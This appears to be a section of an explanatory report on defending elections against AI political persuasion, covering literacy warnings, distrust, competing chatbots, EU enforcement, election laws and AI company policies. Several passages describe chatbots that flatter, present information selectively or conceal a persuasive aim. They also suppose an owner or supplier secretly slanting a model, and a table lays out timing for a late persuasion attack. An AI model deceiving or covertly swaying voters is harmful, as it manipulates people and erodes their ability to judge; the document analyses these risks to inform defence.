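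*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, a preprint by Orchinik and Rand (2026), reports experiments with 3,208 American participants. Before they talked to a chatbot, some were warned that someone can prompt a language model to persuade and that it may present information selectively. This warning cut the change in opinion by 48%, and also revealing which side the chatbot would take made no detectable further difference. A school or newspaper could therefore give the general warning without knowing how any particular chatbot was slanted. Because participants received the warning immediately before the conversation, the experiments do not show whether it would still work weeks or months later.

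Warnings have failed in other settings besides the biased writing assistant described earlier. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,800 people discussed a personal dispute with a flattering chatbot. The labels changed what people thought of the chatbot but not how far it swayed them. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports a shopping experiment in which only 22.3% of those who talked to a chatbot promoting certain products noticed any bias. Explicit labels did not appear to be enough to reveal what the chatbot was doing.

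People may resist a chatbot only when they recognise that it is arguing with them. If so, warnings would work better against campaign bots than against a quietly slanted assistant. The assistant's owner also controls the screen where a warning would have to appear.

### The cost of general distrust

Suspicion of bias also makes true arguments less persuasive. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT, instructed to stay truthful, argued against mistaken beliefs about economics, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Telling people that ChatGPT was biased against their party reduced its effect by 28%, and the share who abandoned the mistaken belief fell from 34.4% to 22.1%. A politician could therefore call a chatbot biased, whether or not it is, to make supporters less likely to accept its corrections.

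Campaigns against misinformation can have a similar drawback. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, tested fact-checks, tips on spotting false news and news reports about misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. In the United States and Poland, most of these measures made people more sceptical of true claims as well as false ones. The effects in Hong Kong were mostly too small to detect. When the team questioned the Americans again a week later, the effects had disappeared.

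Warnings about false news can make people reject true stories too, and how much harm this does depends on how much of what they read is true. If a reader sees 95 true stories and 5 false ones, and a warning makes her reject an extra 5% of each, she rejects 19 more true stories for every additional false one. A warning helps only if it improves her ability to tell the two apart, which most people already do fairly well when asked. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a meta-analysis covering 194,438 participants in 40 countries, found that people rated true news as much more accurate than false news and erred slightly towards doubting true stories.

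The damage may be smaller than these experiments indicate. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a statement from the American Psychological Association, suggests that the design of the studies may have caused some of the added scepticism. It also cites a meta-analysis in which teaching people about manipulation techniques in advance improved their judgment overall.

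Politicians can also benefit from doubt. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes the "liar's dividend", the advantage people gain by dismissing real evidence against them as AI-generated. In August 2024 Donald Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of a large crowd at a Kamala Harris rally was AI-made. In experiments with more than 15,000 Americans, Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno (2024) found that claiming misinformation helped politicians keep support when a scandal was reported in writing, but not when it was shown on video. The data predate convincing AI video, so video evidence may now be easier to dismiss.

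General distrust therefore seems a poor defence. It makes a slanted channel less persuasive, but it also makes the public harder to convince that the channel is slanted. *Lawful but Awful* (2025) raises the related worry that a flood of synthetic content would lead people to dismiss whatever they find inconvenient and accept whatever fits their views.

### When rivals cancel each other out

*Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) presents an economic model in which senders with opposite interests each choose how much to reveal to the same audience. Under fairly general conditions, the audience learns the whole truth, however many senders there are. If the evidence so far favours one side, the other side gains by revealing more, until nothing is left to reveal. The paper also cites settings in which competition has the opposite effect.

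The result depends on the audience hearing every sender and the senders being unable to invent evidence. Neither assumption is safe for AI persuasion, since chatbots make up facts and their users struggle to notice.

When rival campaigns' chatbots hold equal numbers of conversations, their effects cancel out only if the chatbots are equally persuasive. Chen and colleagues found that commercial chatbots persuaded more people when they argued for the liberal side of an issue. If both parties used the same model to talk to every voter, and it moved people 12 points toward one party and 10 toward the other, the first party would gain a net 2 points. A supplier could deliberately create such a gap by making its model argue slightly less well for candidates the supplier disliked. The disadvantaged campaign could switch models, but only if it discovered the problem.

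Timing matters too, because the effect of a conversation fades. Dennis Chong and James Druckman (2010) found that when people heard opposing messages days or weeks apart, they usually gave more weight to the latest one. Suppose two equally persuasive chatbots argue opposite sides to the same voters, each moving them by 12 points, and 40% of that effect survives a month. If one talks to them a month before the election and the other just before it, and the effects simply add, the later chatbot has a net advantage of about 7 points.

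| When the attacker's chatbot talks to voters | When the rival's chatbot answers | Attacker's net gain on polling day (points) |
|---|---|---|
| The day before the vote | The same day | 0 |
| A month before | The day before the vote | −7.2 |
| A month before | Never | 4.8 |
| The day before the vote | Too late | 12 |

An attack works best when it comes too late for the rival to answer. The dangerous period before the vote is about as long as the rival needs to notice the attack, prepare a reply and reach the same people. A campaign that needs three days to do this cannot answer an attack that starts in the last three days before the vote. Like ordinary campaign contact, a late attack would probably matter less in a general election than in a primary or a referendum.

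Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election of 30 September 2023, a fake recording spread on Facebook in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal Progressive Slovakia party, seemed to discuss rigging the vote. He denied it at once, but the country had entered its pre-election silence, when the law restricts campaigning and coverage. His party came second with 18%, behind Robert Fico's Smer with 23%. Nobody has shown that the recording caused the defeat, and a five-point gap is large for a single clip to have caused.

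When one side owns the channel, even a quick reply may not reach the audience. A candidate can respond to a hostile advertisement by buying another one, but cannot add a rebuttal to a chatbot's answer. The candidate has to reach the chatbot's users somewhere else, without knowing who they are or what it told them.

### How long European cases take

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they pose to elections, and the European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide revenue. The Commission opened its first case against X in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million two years later, as So (2025) reports in *Social media platform X fined €120 million for European Union regulation violation*. X then had 90 working days to fix its advertising archive and give researchers access to data, according to the European Audiovisual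 Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. In July 2026 the Commission approved X's compliance plan, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). The case had by then taken 31 months, and it concerned misleading blue checkmarks and transparency rather than the ranking of posts.

The parts of these cases closest to politics have moved slowest. The Commission opened proceedings against Meta on 30 April 2024. In late November 2026 it made Meta's promises to simplify complaints legally binding and gave the company four months to carry them out, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*. The Commission's inquiries into disinformation, the visibility of political posts and tools for monitoring elections were still open.

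The European Commission took over two years to reach a preliminary finding in its case about TikTok's feed, in November 2026. The finding concerned harm to mental health and body image, according to Boston 25 News' *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*. The Commission opened a separate case about election risks on TikTok on 17 December 2024, 11 days after Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the country's vote.

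Regulators also need platforms to tell them what to look at. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that X's three annual risk reports never mentioned Grok, although X had built the chatbot into the platform. The Commission began investigating Grok after a scandal over sexualised images, but the investigation had produced no outcome by December 2026. Vergnolle adds that the American government is pressing Europe to enforce the law less. Bloomberg's *Musk's X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US* (2025) described the fine against X as lower than expected.

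The Commission can move faster when it threatens emergency measures. In April 2024 it announced that it intended to suspend a TikTok feature that rewarded users for watching videos, and TikTok withdrew the feature two days later. That feature was separate and easy to switch off, but the Commission would have to show that a ranking was slanted before suspending it on those grounds.

### What the law can stop before a vote

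| Rule | In force since | What it can stop before a vote |
|---|---|---|
| Texas law on election deepfakes | September 2019 | Deceptive videos in the last 30 days, through the threat of prosecution |
| French law on manipulated information | December 2018 | False claims that someone spreads artificially and on a large scale; a judge decides within 48 hours |
| Brazilian electoral court's rules | October 2022 | Posts that the court finds false; platforms have two hours to remove them, or one hour around polling day |
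| US ruling on AI voices in calls | February 2024 | Unsolicited calls with AI voices |
| EU AI Act's ban on manipulation | February 2025 | Probably little, because officials have to establish significant harm |
| EU regulation on political advertising | October 2025 | Advertisements paid for from outside the EU in the last three months, and advertisements that hide their sponsor |
| EU AI Act's transparency duty | August 2026 | Chatbots that hide that they are AI, but not those that hide their aims |

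Fast court procedures suit individual false statements. The first case under the French law, in 2019, failed. Two left-wing politicians asked a Paris court to make Twitter remove a tweet in which the interior minister had exaggerated an incident at a hospital. The judge refused because the tweet was not wholly false and nobody had shown that its spread was artificial. A chatbot that merely mentions one candidate's achievements first would be even harder to challenge under this law.

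In August 2024 a Brazilian Supreme Court judge ordered internet providers to block X, which had defied orders to suspend accounts and had no legal representative in the country. Access stopped within about a day and returned more than five weeks later, after X complied. The block lasted through the first round of municipal elections. The case shows how quickly a court can act, but the block also cut off millions of people who had done nothing wrong, and a government that controlled its judges could use the same power against critics.

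The AI Act prohibits systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. It is hard to prove that a system changed one voter's decision, and harder to show that the change harmed her. The Act also classes systems intended to influence elections as high-risk, but the duties for such systems had not taken effect by late 2026. A general-purpose assistant is not officially intended to influence elections, so its owner could argue that those duties don't apply to it.

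The EU's political advertising regulation led Google and Meta to stop carrying political ads there, which its drafters had not intended. Google announced in November 2024 that it would withdraw before the rules applied, and Meta followed in July 2025, calling the requirements unworkable. This stopped paid political messages on the largest online advertising networks, but feeds could still recommend ordinary posts for free. When Hungary voted six months after the withdrawal, observers still reported that AI-made material had attacked the government's opponents. The withdrawal probably hurts newcomers most, since established politicians already have large followings.

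More than half of American states have laws on election deepfakes, and courts have struck down some of the strictest. In September 2024, California's governor signed a law that restricted deceptive election media for 120 days before a vote. The maker of a parody video of Kamala Harris sued, and a federal judge blocked most of the law 15 days after it was signed. In 2025 the judge struck it down as a violation of free speech. He also struck down a companion law that required large platforms to remove such material within 72 hours of a report.

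At the federal level, regulators can use only older laws. On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote. The Federal Communications Commission ruled on AI voices after the primary, and fined the consultant behind the calls $6 million that September. In a discussion reported by Bode and Groome, Lia Merivaki, a political scientist at Washington State University, noted that no federal law governs AI in elections and advised states and local officials to act themselves.

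### What AI companies promise

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 graded models on persuasion, alongside risks such as biological weapons, and barred the release of any model that still scored "high" after safeguards. GPT-4o received a "medium" on persuasion in 2024, its only score above "low". In April 2025 OpenAI dropped the persuasion category and said it would instead handle the risk through its rules for model behaviour, its ban on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

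In August 2025, Anthropic relaxed its usage policy, replacing a broad ban on campaign and lobbying content with narrower bans on deceiving voters, disrupting elections and targeting voters. A month later, Google DeepMind expanded its Frontier Safety Framework to cover harmful manipulation. It set a threshold for models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, leading to severe harm on a large scale.

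These rules did not stop a current model from arguing politics on instruction in 2026. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr built their chatbot on a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and told it to promote a policy and conceal that aim. Theirs was an academic experiment. OpenAI might have banned a campaign that did the same, but only after detecting it.

All these policies address misuse by customers or dangerous abilities in a model. An owner who wanted to favour a candidate would need no one's permission to edit the system prompt of a model that had already passed every test, and he would decide whether the edit broke the company's rules. A company can also change those rules when it chooses, as OpenAI did when it removed persuasion from its framework. The system prompts that xAI began publishing after Grok's "white genocide" episode give outsiders something to check, but they do not reveal changes to post-training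 or to the sources a chatbot searches.
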